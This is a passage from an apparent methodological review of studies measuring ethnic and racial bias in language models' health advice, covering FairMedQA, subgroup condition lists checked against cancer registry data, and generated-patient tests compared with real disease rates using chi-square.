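Two well-known studies seem to conflict with these results. Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social or demographic descriptions of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple testing.

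According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, Omar and colleagues checked for sampling noise by rerunning 100 of the cases five times, and found no significant difference between the repetitions. The overall percentages were therefore stable, although individual patients' answers could still have changed often. The reruns repeated the same text, so they did not test whether wording affected the answers.

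With so many answers, sampling noise cannot explain a sixfold difference, and rewording that keeps the same meaning is unlikely to explain it either. Smaller differences, including those between ethnic groups, are harder to judge without testing paraphrases. Agreement among nine models doesn't rule out an effect of wording, because all of them were given the same descriptions and the same quirk of phrasing could have affected them all.

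The other study introduced FairMedQA, a benchmark that Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) first published as *AMQA*. They took 801 medical exam questions whose answers should not depend on the patient's race, sex or income, and wrote versions with patients from groups they considered privileged or unprivileged. GPT-4.1's accuracy was over 10 percentage points higher for the privileged groups, and the gap for the most biased of the five models was over 28 points. Young and Matthews cite a later version of the study, which reports gaps of 3 to 19 points for twelve models.

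For the benchmark, one language model wrote background descriptions intended to provoke bias, rather than just changing a word such as "White" to "Black". Another model checked whether each description changed GPT-4o mini's answer, and if it didn't, the first model could revise it up to twice. This procedure can select answer changes that have nothing to do with the patient's group. If any rewording flipped 14% of answers at random, three attempts would produce at least one flip for 36% of the questions.

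Xiao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for more stable answers, but their evaluation setup includes no reruns or paraphrases. If 15% of the answers to 801 questions flipped at random, some would become right and others wrong, and the overall gap in accuracy would rarely exceed 3 points, so random flips alone probably don't explain the larger gaps. The cause of those gaps is unclear. For example, a description of a poor patient may contain more distracting details than a description of a rich one, and a model might do worse because of the details rather than the poverty.

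A comparison with an older benchmark supports this concern. When only the stated race changed in that benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 4.2 percentage points between White and Black patients. The gap was 18.7 points in FairMedQA, which adds background descriptions. FairMedQA therefore shows how much a well-chosen background story can reduce a model's accuracy, but not how often a patient would get a worse answer just for mentioning their ethnic group.

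### Tests for free text

The most sensitive measures Yang and colleagues used need the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers, so they don't work for lists of health problems. Researchers studying such lists have to work with the text itself, for example by counting how often a condition appears or calculating a distance between two groups' answers.

Distances need special care because they cannot be negative. Unlike a difference in answer length, which chance can shift in either direction, the measured distance between two identical groups can only be pushed above its true value of zero. For example, if two groups have the same mix of topics, spread evenly over ten clusters, and the 50 topics found for each group are random draws from that mix, the Jensen–Shannon divergence will average about 0.065 bits. The smallest values in the subgroup study are about this size.

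Researchers can measure this effect by randomly dividing the 1,000 "Asian American" answers into two sets of 500, running the whole analysis on each set, and calculating the distance between them. For the subgroup study, this would include choosing the best of the 135 clustering settings separately for each set. Repeating the split many times would show what distances to expect from sampling and clustering alone. Researchers would also have to recalculate the distances between ethnic groups using 500 answers per group, because smaller sets produce larger distances by chance.

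Repeating the whole analysis 100 times would take 27,000 clustering runs. If the researchers clustered all the groups' answers together once, they would only have to recount the topics for each split.

Shuffling the group labels gives a p-value for a difference. The researchers would pool the Korean and "Asian American" answers, split them at random into two new sets of 1,000, and calculate the distance between the sets. They would repeat this 10,000 times. If 100 of the shuffled distances were at least as large as the original distance, the p-value would be about 1%. Yang and colleagues used this method to test for sampling noise in yes-or-no answers, but it works with any measure, including distances between texts.

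Neither method accounts for the effect of wording if all the answers come from one prompt. To account for it, researchers need many paraphrases with the same meaning, and they should use each one for every group. Replacing "important health issues" with "health issues I should know about" probably keeps the meaning, but "health issues that are more common in my group" changes it.

With several wordings, the shuffling also has to change, because answers to the same wording have something in common. Researchers should swap the two groups' labels for either all the answers to a wording or none of them. There are more than a million possible arrangements with 20 wordings, but only 32 with five. The lowest possible p-value for a difference in either direction is then 6.25%, so the test could never reach the 5% level, however large the difference was. The audit by Young and Matthews had the same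 limitation with its six acute-pain cases, where the lowest possible p-value was about 3%, too high to be significant after correction for seven comparisons.

For a single condition, the analysis can be simpler. Suppose researchers ask the same question in 20 wordings, once for Korean Americans and once for "Asian Americans", and calculate for each wording how much more often the Korean American answers mention stomach cancer. If the average difference is 6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 10 points between wordings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. The model probably mentions stomach cancer more often for Korean Americans, and not just in response to one wording, but the increase could be anywhere from barely noticeable to substantial.

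## Checking the listed conditions against disease statistics

A long and varied list of conditions is useful only if the conditions matter to the group. Disease statistics can help to judge this, but researchers first have to choose whether to look for conditions that are common in the group, that are more common there than in other groups, or that a person can do something about.

### Common, more common and worth acting on

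Heart disease is common among Asian Americans, but it doesn't seem to be more common than it is among other Americans. *US Cancer Mortality Trends Among Asian and Pacific Islander Populations* reports that cancer has overtaken it as their leading cause of death. *Disparities in Cancer Mortality among Disaggregated Asian American Subpopulations, 2018–2021* notes that heart disease is still the leading cause of death in the other racial and ethnic groups. Like diabetes for Chinese Americans, heart disease belongs on the list even though it doesn't distinguish the group.

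A ranking of causes of death within a group does not show how that group compares with others. Cancer can rank first in a group with many deaths from heart disease if cancer causes even more. Comparing groups requires rates, usually adjusted for age, because most diseases are more common in older populations.

Adjusting for age can change which group has the highest rate. Park, Vodinh‐Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Disaggregation of Hepatobiliary Cancer Mortality Among Asian Americans*, counted US deaths from cancers of the liver, gallbladder and bile ducts between 2005 and 2020. Before adjustment, the rates per 100,000 people a year were 15.9 for Japanese Americans, 14.5 for Vietnamese Americans and 12.9 for Korean Americans. After adjustment, the Vietnamese rate (15.2) and the Korean rate (13.8) were the two highest, and the Japanese rate was below both. More than a third of the Japanese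 Americans were 60 or older, compared with about one in six in the other two groups.

Both kinds of rate are correct. The unadjusted rate shows how many Japanese Americans die of these cancers, which is what "common" means. The adjusted rate is better for deciding whether a 50-year-old Korean American has more reason to worry than a 50-year-old Japanese American.

The listed entries also differ in whether a reader can act on them. Someone who learns about hepatitis B can ask for a blood test or a vaccine. The Burmese, Hmong, Mongolian, Nepalese and Sri Lankan lists in the subgroup study include "genetic predispositions", which doesn't point the reader to any action.

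A warning can also help one group more because its members tend to be diagnosed late. In a fact sheet on Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, the American Cancer Society (2026) reports that 58% of lung cancers in Vietnamese people have spread to distant parts of the body at diagnosis, compared with 44% in White people. Screening can find lung cancer earlier, so a reminder about screening might help Vietnamese Americans more even if the disease were equally common in both groups.

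### Checking one model with another

Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues asked Google's Gemini, with web search turned on, whether each listed condition was common in the group. Gemini gave an answer and a reason, and people used the reason to check the source. The researchers also set Gemini's temperature to 0 to keep its answers to the search results, but this doesn't stop a model from misreading a web page or adding information that isn't there.

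The prompt did not match the aim. Its question was whether the condition was "more common among" the group, so the correct answer for heart disease might be no, even though the disease belongs on the list. The prompt also did not specify a comparison group. Park and colleagues found that Chinese Americans die of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, at about twice the rate of White Americans, and Vietnamese Americans at more than three times that rate. Whether liver cancer is "more common among" Chinese Americans therefore depends on which of these groups they are compared with.

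The paper reports no overall accuracy rate. The 21 groups' lists contain 643 entries in total, but the researchers don't say how many of these Gemini confirmed or how often the human reviewers overruled it. They set out to find false information as well as omissions, but they name no false entries. Perhaps there were none, or perhaps some entries failed and the researchers left them out of the paper, which highlights only "notable" confirmed conditions.

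Using one model to check another also risks shared mistakes. GPT-3.5 and Gemini were probably trained on many of the same web pages, so both may repeat the same false claim about, say, Laotian Americans. Web search reduces this risk only if it finds better sources. Reviewers who start from Gemini's reason see the evidence Gemini selected, so they may be less likely to notice contrary evidence.

Search results that agree are not always independent evidence, since ten pages can all go back to one survey. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues warn of a similar problem in training data, where striking findings appear many times because news articles and scholarly papers repeat them.

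Researchers could measure how reliable such a checker is before they trust it. They could give Gemini 100 pairs, each a condition and an ethnic group, half of them true and half false according to a cancer registry or a large survey, and count its mistakes in each half. A checker that confirmed nearly everything would make few mistakes on the true pairs but many on the false ones.

### What the answers got right

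The researchers confirmed that the model had listed trauma or post-traumatic stress disorder for the Bhutanese, Burmese, Cambodian, Hmong and Laotian groups, which include many refugees. It had also listed ageing, rheumatoid arthritis and Alzheimer's disease for the Okinawan group, and metabolic syndrome (a combination of problems such as high blood pressure and high blood sugar) and gallbladder disease for Indian Americans.

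Some of the evidence behind these confirmations concerns people in Asia. For trauma in the Burmese group, the researchers cite a study of medics in the conflict zones of eastern Myanmar. For gallbladder disease, they cite a 2003 article in an Indian medical journal that calls gallbladder cancer an "Indian" disease.

In American death records, however, Korean Americans had the highest death rate from gallbladder cancer of the six Asian groups that Park and colleagues studied, at 0.72 per 100,000. Indian Americans had a lower death rate than White Americans from cancers of the liver, gallbladder and bile ducts combined, 3.9 against 6.9. The entry could still be correct, because gallbladder disease also includes gallstones, and death rates don't measure how many people fall ill. But the Indian article alone was not enough to confirm it for Indian Americans.

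Disease rates can change a great deal when people move. *The temporal trend of women's cancer in Changle, China* reports that the breast cancer rate among women in Changle in 2008–2012 was about 80% lower than among Chinese American women. A checker that relied on statistics from China would have badly underestimated the risk for Chinese Americans.

### What the answers missed

The researchers checked the lists for omissions against a review by Zavala, Bracci and colleagues (2021), *Cancer health disparities in racial/ethnic minorities in the United States*. They found that the lists lacked several cancers that are unusually common in particular groups. The table shows three of them, with new cases per 100,000 people a year.

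| Missing condition | Rate in the group | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders combined | White Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer in Hmong women (California) | 36.6 | 11.8 | 8.0 |
| Stomach cancer in Korean Americans | 17.8 | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| Liver cancer in Vietnamese Americans | 22.2 | 11.0 | 7.6 |

The cervical cancer rates come from the subgroup study, which takes them from a 2010 paper on cervical screening. The stomach and liver cancer rates for the two groups come from registry data for 2018–2022, which Wagle and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Cancer statistics for Asian American, Native Hawaiian, and Pacific Islander people, 2026*. The comparison rates come from the American Cancer Society's fact sheet on that paper.

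Other registry studies support the choice of groups. *Disparities in Gastrointestinal Cancer Incidence* reports the highest stomach cancer rates in Korean, Japanese and some Pacific Islander groups. *Liver Cancer Etiology in Asian Subgroups*, which covers 31,671 Californian patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, reports the highest rates in American Indian, Latino and Southeast Asian people, especially Cambodians and Vietnamese.

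The omission of liver cancer from the Vietnamese list is particularly odd because the model included "hepatocellular carcinoma" on the Chinese list, and only there, although Vietnamese Americans have a higher rate of the disease. Hepatitis B, a major cause of liver cancer, was on nearly all the lists, so the Vietnamese list probably included the cause but not the cancer.

Because the researchers extracted only headings, all these omissions are certain for the lists but not for the answers themselves.

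The researchers also judged omissions by a different standard from listed conditions. They counted breast cancer as missing for Chinese, Filipino, Korean and Vietnamese women because these women have a higher risk of HER2-positive breast cancer, a type whose cells carry too much of a protein that promotes growth. But White women have a higher overall rate of breast cancer than Asian American and Pacific Islander women as a combined group. If the model had listed breast cancer, Gemini might well have classified it as not more common in these groups.

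Breast cancer still belongs on the lists, because it is common and women can be screened for it. In *ACS Report Reveals Native Hawaiian Women in U.S. Have Highest Breast Cancer* (2026), a press release about Wagle and colleagues' paper, the American Cancer Society adds that the rate is rising by 3% to 5% a year among Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese women. It would be better to judge listed and missing conditions by the same standard.

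The researchers used a review of cancer to check for omissions, so they did not check whether the lists lacked other important diseases, such as those of the lung, kidney or blood. Even for cancers, the paper gives only examples of omissions. It does not mention thyroid cancer in Filipino Americans, for instance, which is frequent even after allowing for more sensitive detection, according to UCSF's *Uncovering the Hidden Drivers Behind Rising Cancer Rates in Asian American Communities* (2026).

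### Tracing figures to their source

The subgroup study's liver cancer figures show how a claim can pass from paper to paper. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues write that Laotians, Vietnamese and Cambodians have rates eight to nine times higher than other Asian groups in California. Zavala and colleagues make the same claim, and both papers cite the same study of Californian patients. Someone searching the web would therefore find two papers that agree because they share a source.

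National figures don't fit the claim. According to an American Cancer Society press release on its 2016 statistics, the liver cancer rate was 66.1 per 100,000 for Laotian men and 51.9 for Vietnamese men. These rates were two to four times those for Chinese (21.7), Korean (26) and Filipino men (16.7). They were eight to ten times as high only when compared with the rate for Indian and Pakistani men, which was the lowest (6.5). Perhaps the original comparison was with a low-risk group and somebody later shortened it to "other Asian groups". California's rates might also differ from the national ones, but probably not by that much.

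The cervical cancer figures may also have been repeated from one paper to another. *Evaluating Human Papillomavirus eHealth in Hmong Adolescents to Promote Vaccinations* gives the Hmong rate as over four times the White rate and three times the rate for other Asian American women. The ratios in the subgroup study are 4.6 and 3.1, so the two papers probably rely on the same data. The risk may well be that high, but the matching ratios add little evidence for it.

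Two recent sources disagree about stomach cancer risk. The University of California, San Francisco says Korean Americans are five times more likely than White Americans to develop it, while the 2018–2022 rates show they are about three times as likely. The larger number may come from earlier years or from one region. A model that searched the web could repeat either number, and a reviewer who found the matching page would accept it.

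In the introduction to the subgroup study, the researchers put the cancer rate among Laotian women at over nine times the rate among White women. They cite the White House's *A National Strategy to Advance Equity, Justice, and Opportunity* (2023), an index of links to plans from 32 federal agencies. The index itself contains no cancer figures, so readers would have to search the plans to find the claim's source.

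The claim cannot be right for new cases of all cancers combined. White women's rate of breast cancer alone is 139.5 per 100,000, and nine times that is 1,256. In Wagle and colleagues' data, which include Laotians, no group has an overall cancer rate above 474.5. Those overall rates combine men and women, but that could not explain such a large gap. The ninefold figure may originally have been for a single cancer, such as liver cancer.

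The source for the introduction's diabetes figures is also doubtful. The researchers cite the CDC's Web-based Injury Statistics Query and Reporting System, which, judging by its name, covers injuries and not chronic diseases.

The paper's table of conditions shared with the "Asian American" list contains an error, giving the Vietnamese group 29 shared conditions out of a total of 26. Another table shows six Vietnamese conditions that are not on that list, so the correct number is probably 20. With 20, the groups share 406 of their 643 entries with the list, or 63%, which matches the 0.63 that the researchers report. With 29, the share would be 65%. The error is therefore probably a misprint that didn't affect the rest of the analysis.

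These errors show why a checker, whether a person or a model, needs to trace a number back to the data. An answer that repeated the ninefold claim about Laotian women could pass a web check, because a published paper contains it. The errors don't mean that GPT-3.5's answers were better or worse than the researchers found.

### Precision and recall

The search for false entries and the search for omissions correspond to two standard measures. Precision is the share of what a model lists that is correct, and recall is the share of what it should list that it does list:

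precision = correct conditions listed / all conditions listed

recall = reference conditions listed / all conditions on the reference list

In an invented example, a panel of doctors agrees that an answer for Korean American adults should cover ten conditions: stomach cancer, liver cancer, colorectal cancer, hepatitis B, diabetes, high blood pressure, heart disease, stroke, osteoporosis and depression. A model lists eight: hepatitis B, diabetes, high blood pressure, heart disease, osteoporosis, depression, vitamin D deficiency and "cancer".

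Six of the model's eight entries match the reference list exactly, so precision is 6/8, or 75%. The reference list has ten conditions, so recall is 6/10, or 60%.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers treat "cancer". If they count it as covering all three cancers on the reference list, precision rises to 7/8 (88%) and recall to 9/10 (90%), with only stroke missing. This lenient rule makes the answer look nearly complete even though it never mentions the stomach, so the strict rule is more sensible for health advice.

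The reference list can also be wrong. If the doctors later agreed that they should have included vitamin D deficiency, the same answer's strict precision would rise from 75% to 88% and its recall from 60% to 64%.

A model can raise its recall by listing more conditions. An answer that listed 30 conditions, including all ten on the reference list, would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 33%. Researchers therefore need to report both numbers. They also need to calculate them for each answer and then average them, because a list pooled from 1,000 answers includes conditions that few users would see.

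Both measures treat all conditions alike, so leaving out stomach cancer lowers recall as much as leaving out osteoporosis. Researchers can give serious conditions more weight. If stomach cancer counted three times, the ten conditions would have a total weight of 12, and strict recall would fall from 60% to 50%. But doctors may disagree about what the weights should be.

The subgroup study could have used its 643 existing checks to report precision for its pooled lists. It could not have reported recall, because the researchers had examples of missing cancers but no complete reference list for any group. Both measures apply to lists and don't test whether a condition appears at the right rate, which can be tested when a model invents patients.

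### What the statistics leave out

A complete reference list would be hard to write for many groups because the statistics don't exist. The most recent national cancer table, by Wagle and colleagues, covers eight Asian American groups: Chinese, Japanese, Filipino, Korean, Vietnamese, Cambodian, Laotian, and a combined group of Indians and Pakistanis. Twelve of the 21 groups in the subgroup study have no separate entry, including the Hmong, Burmese, Nepalese and Bangladeshi groups. The table therefore cannot confirm the study's most striking omission, cervical cancer in Hmong women.

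One reason is that rates based on few cases are imprecise. If a group of 100,000 people has ten new cases of a cancer in a year, its rate is 10 per 100,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 18. A group of a million with 100 cases has the same rate and an interval of about 8 to 12. If the general population's rate were also 10 per 100,000, researchers couldn't tell whether the cancer was half as common in the smaller group or nearly twice as common.

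Statisticians can get larger numbers by merging groups or pooling years, but both methods have drawbacks. *Cancer Distribution Among Asian, Native Hawaiian, and Pacific Islander Subgroups*, by Bock, Henley and colleagues, examined cancer cases from 2015 to 2019 in 25 groups but merged Cambodian, Hmong, Laotian and Thai people in some analyses. A merged figure may not be accurate for any of the four. A 2026 review, *Hepatocellular Carcinoma in Southeast Asian Americans*, sometimes relies on figures for Asians as a whole, which it treats as suggestions to investigate rather than firm evidence about each Southeast Asian group.

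Bock and colleagues also report the share of each group's cancer cases that each type of cancer makes up. They found that colorectal cancer was the most common cancer among Cambodian, Hmong and Laotian people, which is good evidence that it belongs on those groups' lists. Because these figures are shares rather than rates, they don't show that members of these groups get colorectal cancer more often than other Americans. A cancer can make up a large share of the cases in a group that has few cases overall.

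Pooling many years of data hides changes in disease rates, and old figures go out of date faster for some groups than for others. According to Park and colleagues, the death rate from hepatocellular carcinoma rose by an average of 3.4% a year among Indian Americans between 2005 and 2020, and fell by 2.3% a year among Korean Americans. Over the 15 years, these changes compound to a rise of about 65% and a fall of about 30%. A reference list from 2005 would therefore have overstated the gap between the two groups in 2020.

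The two numbers that make up a rate can also come from sources that record ethnicity differently. Park and colleagues took deaths from death certificates, where a relative or a doctor may have reported the ethnic group, and population figures from a census survey, where people or members of their household report it. If a doctor records a Hmong woman as "Other Asian" or Laotian, her death is missing from the Hmong rate and may be counted in another group's. The researchers excluded "Other Asian" and multiracial people.

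Birthplace also matters within a group. *Variability in Cancer Risk and Outcomes Within US Latinos* reports that in California between 1988 and 2004, Latino men born in the United States had an 86% higher rate of liver cancer than Latino men born abroad. For Asian Americans, the subgroup study cites research in which Chinese and Filipino women under 55 who were born in the United States had more HER2-positive breast cancer than White women of the same age. A single figure for "Filipino Americans" can therefore be wrong for both recent immigrants and their American-born daughters, and a chatbot given only the group's name has no information about the user's birthplace.

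### Rules on detailed categories

American data should eventually improve. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the standards for federal statistics, changed how federal agencies must ask about race and ethnicity. Agencies have to use a single combined question, add a category for Middle Eastern or North African people, and collect detailed categories by default (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An agency that asks about race would normally have to record that someone is Korean or Vietnamese, not just Asian.

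The change is slow. OMB (2024) gave agencies until 28 March 2029 to bring their existing data collections into line with the new standards. In September 2025, OMB (2025) kept the standards in force but moved that deadline to 28 September 2029. Agencies must also submit plans for the change, and OMB (2026) has postponed the deadline for these plans a second time, to 28 March 2027.

Health statistics will take even longer. The cancer rates for 2018–2022 came out in August 2026, nearly four years after the last cases. If an agency waited until the new deadline and then needed five full years of cases, comparable figures from the new categories would appear around 2038. Agencies that already collect detailed categories can publish sooner. Even with the new categories, some rates will remain too uncertain to use because the groups are small.

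In the United Kingdom, the usual categories divide Asian people differently. The 2021 census of England and Wales had separate boxes for Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese people, and another for any other Asian background. Statistics that use these categories can show whether Indian and Pakistani people differ in their risk of a disease, which Wagle and colleagues' American cancer rates cannot. But Korean, Vietnamese and Filipino people all fall under "other", so a British researcher checking a chatbot's warning about stomach cancer in Koreans would have less relevant data than an American one.

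## Comparing generated patients with real disease rates

A list of conditions shows whether a model connects a disease with a group, but not how strongly. To measure the strength, researchers can start with a disease instead of a group, ask the model many times to describe a patient who has it, and compare the ethnic mix of the generated patients with that of real ones.

### The original test

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, used this test on OpenAI's GPT-4 to find out whether it could supply realistic cases for teaching medical students. They wrote ten prompts and ran each one 100 times for each of 18 diseases. With 1,000 patients per disease, they had a good chance of detecting a gap of 7 percentage points between the generated patients and real ones.

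The racial mix of the generated patients differed significantly from the real one for every disease. Of the 1,000 patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 966 were Black. Black Americans have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but the model greatly exaggerated the difference. Asian patients were generally too rare, except among patients with hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where they were too common.

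Zack and colleagues also tried to correct the demographic mix of the generated patients by changing the prompt. Asking GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group made little difference. Asking it to avoid bias produced more women and more Black patients for all the diseases, whatever the real rates were.

Other researchers have since reused the method. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* applies it to men and women across 15 heart and circulatory conditions. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the original test on two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They subtracted each group's share of real patients from its share of invented ones, so a positive gap means the model described the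 group too often.

| Model | Median gap for Black patients | Diseases with a gap above 20 points for at least one racial group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +15 points | 12 of 18 |
| o3-mini | +44 points | 14 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +31 points | 16 of 18 |

The comparison is rough because the GPT-4 figures come from the original study and the prompts were not identical, but there is no sign that reasoning solved the problem.

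### Five models told to follow the real rates

In *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2025) tested five models on ten of the 18 diseases: COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia, tuberculosis, hepatitis B, HIV, diabetes, lupus, multiple sclerosis, sarcoidosis and prostate cancer. They ran ten prompts ten times each, generating 100 patients per disease for each model, or 5,000 in total. In the system prompt, they told the models to assign race according to the real US distributions and to avoid stereotypes.

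They compared the invented and real patients with a chi-square test, which uses the formula

χ² = Σ (*O*ᵢ − *E*ᵢ)² / *E*ᵢ

where *O*ᵢ is the number of invented patients from group *i*, and *E*ᵢ is the number expected if the model followed the real distribution. A perfect match gives 0.

Suppose 50% of real patients are White, 30% Black and 20% Asian, and a model describes 40 White, 30 Black and 30 Asian patients. The chi-square is 10²/50 + 0²/30 + 10²/20 = 7. With three groups, a value at least this high would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

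All five models deviated significantly from the real distribution for all ten diseases, even after correction for multiple tests. Xing and Gouliev therefore ranked the models by their average chi-square over the ten diseases. They also had the models diagnose ten real emergency cases, with the patient described as Black, White, Hispanic or Asian, which gave 60 comparisons between groups for each model.

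| Model | Average chi-square for generated patients | Significant differences in diagnosis (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 152 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 164 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 170 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 184 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 211 | 2 |

The two tests rank the models differently. Gemini had the most distorted mix of patients but only two significant differences in diagnosis, fewer than the roughly three expected by chance at the 5% level. Grok was in the middle on patient mix and clearly worst on diagnosis. A distorted patient mix is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will diagnose people differently because of their race.

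Xing and Gouliev also connected DeepSeek to a web search and a database of real cases with expert diagnoses. The average difference in rank between groups fell from 0.26 to 0.16 places, though one of the 60 comparisons became statistically significant. They did not try this setup on the generated patients.

### What the chi-square hides

Chi-square grows with the number of patients even if the percentages stay the same. In the example with three groups, 1,000 patients with the same mix would give a chi-square of 70 instead of 7. The values for the five models are comparable in this respect because each produced 100 patients per disease, but they can't be compared with values from a study that used 1,000. The percentage-point gaps that Docking and colleagues report don't grow with the number of patients.

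Averaging over diseases causes another difficulty, because the same behaviour can count more for one disease than for another. If all *n* invented patients belong to a group whose real share is *p*, the formula simplifies to *n*(1 − *p*)/*p*. With 100 patients, this is 200 if the group makes up a third of real patients, but 567, nearly three times as much, if it makes up 15%.

The published p-values suggest that this affected the ranking. Working back from them gives a chi-square of roughly 380 to 580 for prostate cancer, depending on the model, which is between a quarter and just over a third of each model's total. For sarcoidosis, the subject of one of the best-known stereotypes, undoing the correction for multiple tests gives exactly the same p-value for all five models. They almost certainly produced the same racial mix, most likely 100 Black patients out of 100. The small gap between,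 say, DeepSeek and Grok is therefore weak evidence of which is less biased.

### Typical patients and wrong rates

A model can produce a distorted mix of patients even if it has accurate information about the real mix. Suppose 60% of people with a disease are White and 40% are Black. A model asked for one typical patient can reasonably describe a White one. If it does this 100 times, no single answer is wrong, but the chi-square comparing the answers with the real rates is 67. Docking and colleagues also note that models may default to prototypical cases.

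However, the "typical" patient a model describes cannot always come from the most common patient group. For one disease, DeepSeek-R1 described Black patients 81 percentage points too often, so their real share was at most 19%, and at least one other group must have been larger. In a sample of 20 cases, Docking and colleagues found that the model justified its choices with phrases such as "more prevalent in" but cited no figures. It apparently treated a higher risk in one group as a reason to put that group in nearly every case.

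A model told to follow the real distribution may have the right figures and still fail to match them, because models are bad at following any distribution one answer at a time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A in all 200 runs, but when they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

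Across five such tasks, the average total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to match the target, was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per run and 0.03 when it described the distribution. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the one-answer error only to 0.43. For some targets, the model's probabilities were so lopsided that restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2.

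The models that Xing and Gouliev tested faced much the same task, since each run produced one patient and had no record of the previous ones. The models did fail to follow the instruction, but one would expect the same of a model with perfect statistics, so the failure isn't evidence that their information about disease rates is wrong.

Asking a model directly for the percentages is a better test of whether it knows them. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models (2024)* calls the difference between stating a distribution and simulating it a "knowledge-to-simulation gap", and recommends having the model state the distribution and other software sample from it. For teaching cases, a program could pick each patient's group at random according to real statistics and ask the model only for the rest of the description.

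Distorted output would still be a problem even if a model stated accurate percentages when asked. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three models to predict how people in 66 countries and regions had answered survey questions. For 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model was most likely to give. Someone who reads a generated case sees only what the model produces, so they don't benefit from a correct percentage it would have given in answer to another question.

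Stated percentages can also score well by coincidence. Liu and colleagues found that these percentages tended to be too even, which gave one model an excellent score for Mongolia, where opinions were evenly spread. A model that guessed similar shares for every ethnic group would likewise do well on a disease that affects all the groups about equally.

Researchers also cannot assume that models can state accurate statistics. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared models with ten US data sources, including national health surveys. They scored the models from 0 (no better than a crude guess) to 100 (statistically indistinguishable from the data). The best models averaged 22 when the researchers asked about one person at a time and read off the probabilities of the possible answers, and 41 when they asked for the percentage directly.

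Scores were lower for questions that combined several characteristics, such as the chance that a 45-year-old woman of a certain weight has diabetes. On a set of these questions, giving everybody the national average would have scored 46, about the same as or better than every model tested. Web search did not help GPT-4.1 on the 11 tasks where it had scored zero. Asking directly gives better figures, but they can still be far from the real rates.

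None of these studies asked the same models both to generate patients and to give racial percentages for the same diseases. This would be simple to do, and would show whether a model that overrepresents a group also gives wrong statistics. Suppose 35% of real patients with a disease are Black, but a model describes a Black patient every time. If the model gives the correct figure when asked, only its generated patients are distorted, but if it gives 90%, its statistics are wrong too.

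### Who has the disease and who is at risk

The test measures what share of the generated patients belong to each group. People who want to know their own risk need to know how common the disease is within their group, so even a perfect mix of patients would not show that a model gives them good advice.

In a hypothetical town with 6,000 White and 600 Asian residents, a disease affects 1% of the White residents (60 people) and 5% of the Asian residents (30 people). Two thirds of the patients are White, but an Asian resident has five times the risk. A model that described only Asian patients would do very badly on the generated-patient test, with a chi-square of 200 for 100 patients. Associating the disease with Asian people could lead the model to give an Asian resident a useful warning, but it might also lead the model to overlook the disease in a White resident, even though most patients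 are White.

The studies also treat Asian patients as one group, so their hepatitis B results cannot show whether a model mostly describes Vietnamese or Indian patients. Extending the test to the 21 groups in the subgroup study would require each group's share of patients, which is often unknown.

### Diseases and ethnic groups in training text

The distortion may come partly from how often diseases and ethnic groups appear together in training text. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, counted such pairings for 89 diseases and six racial or ethnic groups in the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection. They then calculated the probability that models trained only on the Pile assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America". This let them rank the groups for each disease by text counts and by model probabilities. They could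 add real disease rates for only 15 of the 89 diseases.

The models' rankings had almost no correlation with the real rates. They usually matched the text somewhat better, but still not well. White people were mentioned most often in the text for 87 of the 89 diseases, but the models often ranked another group first. Newer models such as Llama 3 did not match the real rates well either, and further training on medical text or human preferences did not fix this. Llama 2 models tended to favour Black patients when the sentence was in English or Spanish, and White patients when it was in Chinese or French.

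The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence of inaccuracy than it seems, because the comparison confuses the two questions from the town example. The real figures were disease rates within each group, and Indigenous people often had the highest rate. But a sentence about who patients "usually" are concerns each group's share of patients, and Indigenous people are a small part of the US population. A model that ranked White people first could be right about who patients usually are and still match the real rates poorly.

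Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) compared training text with model output more directly in *Seeds of Stereotypes*. They searched RedPajama, another public collection of training text, for the 18 diseases from the GPT-4 study and counted the racial terms within 50 words on either side of each mention. Only about 8% of mentions had a racial term nearby. Of those terms, 46% referred to Black people, who make up 12% of the US population, and 38% to White people, who make up 58%. Just under 6% referred to Asian people, close to their share of the population.

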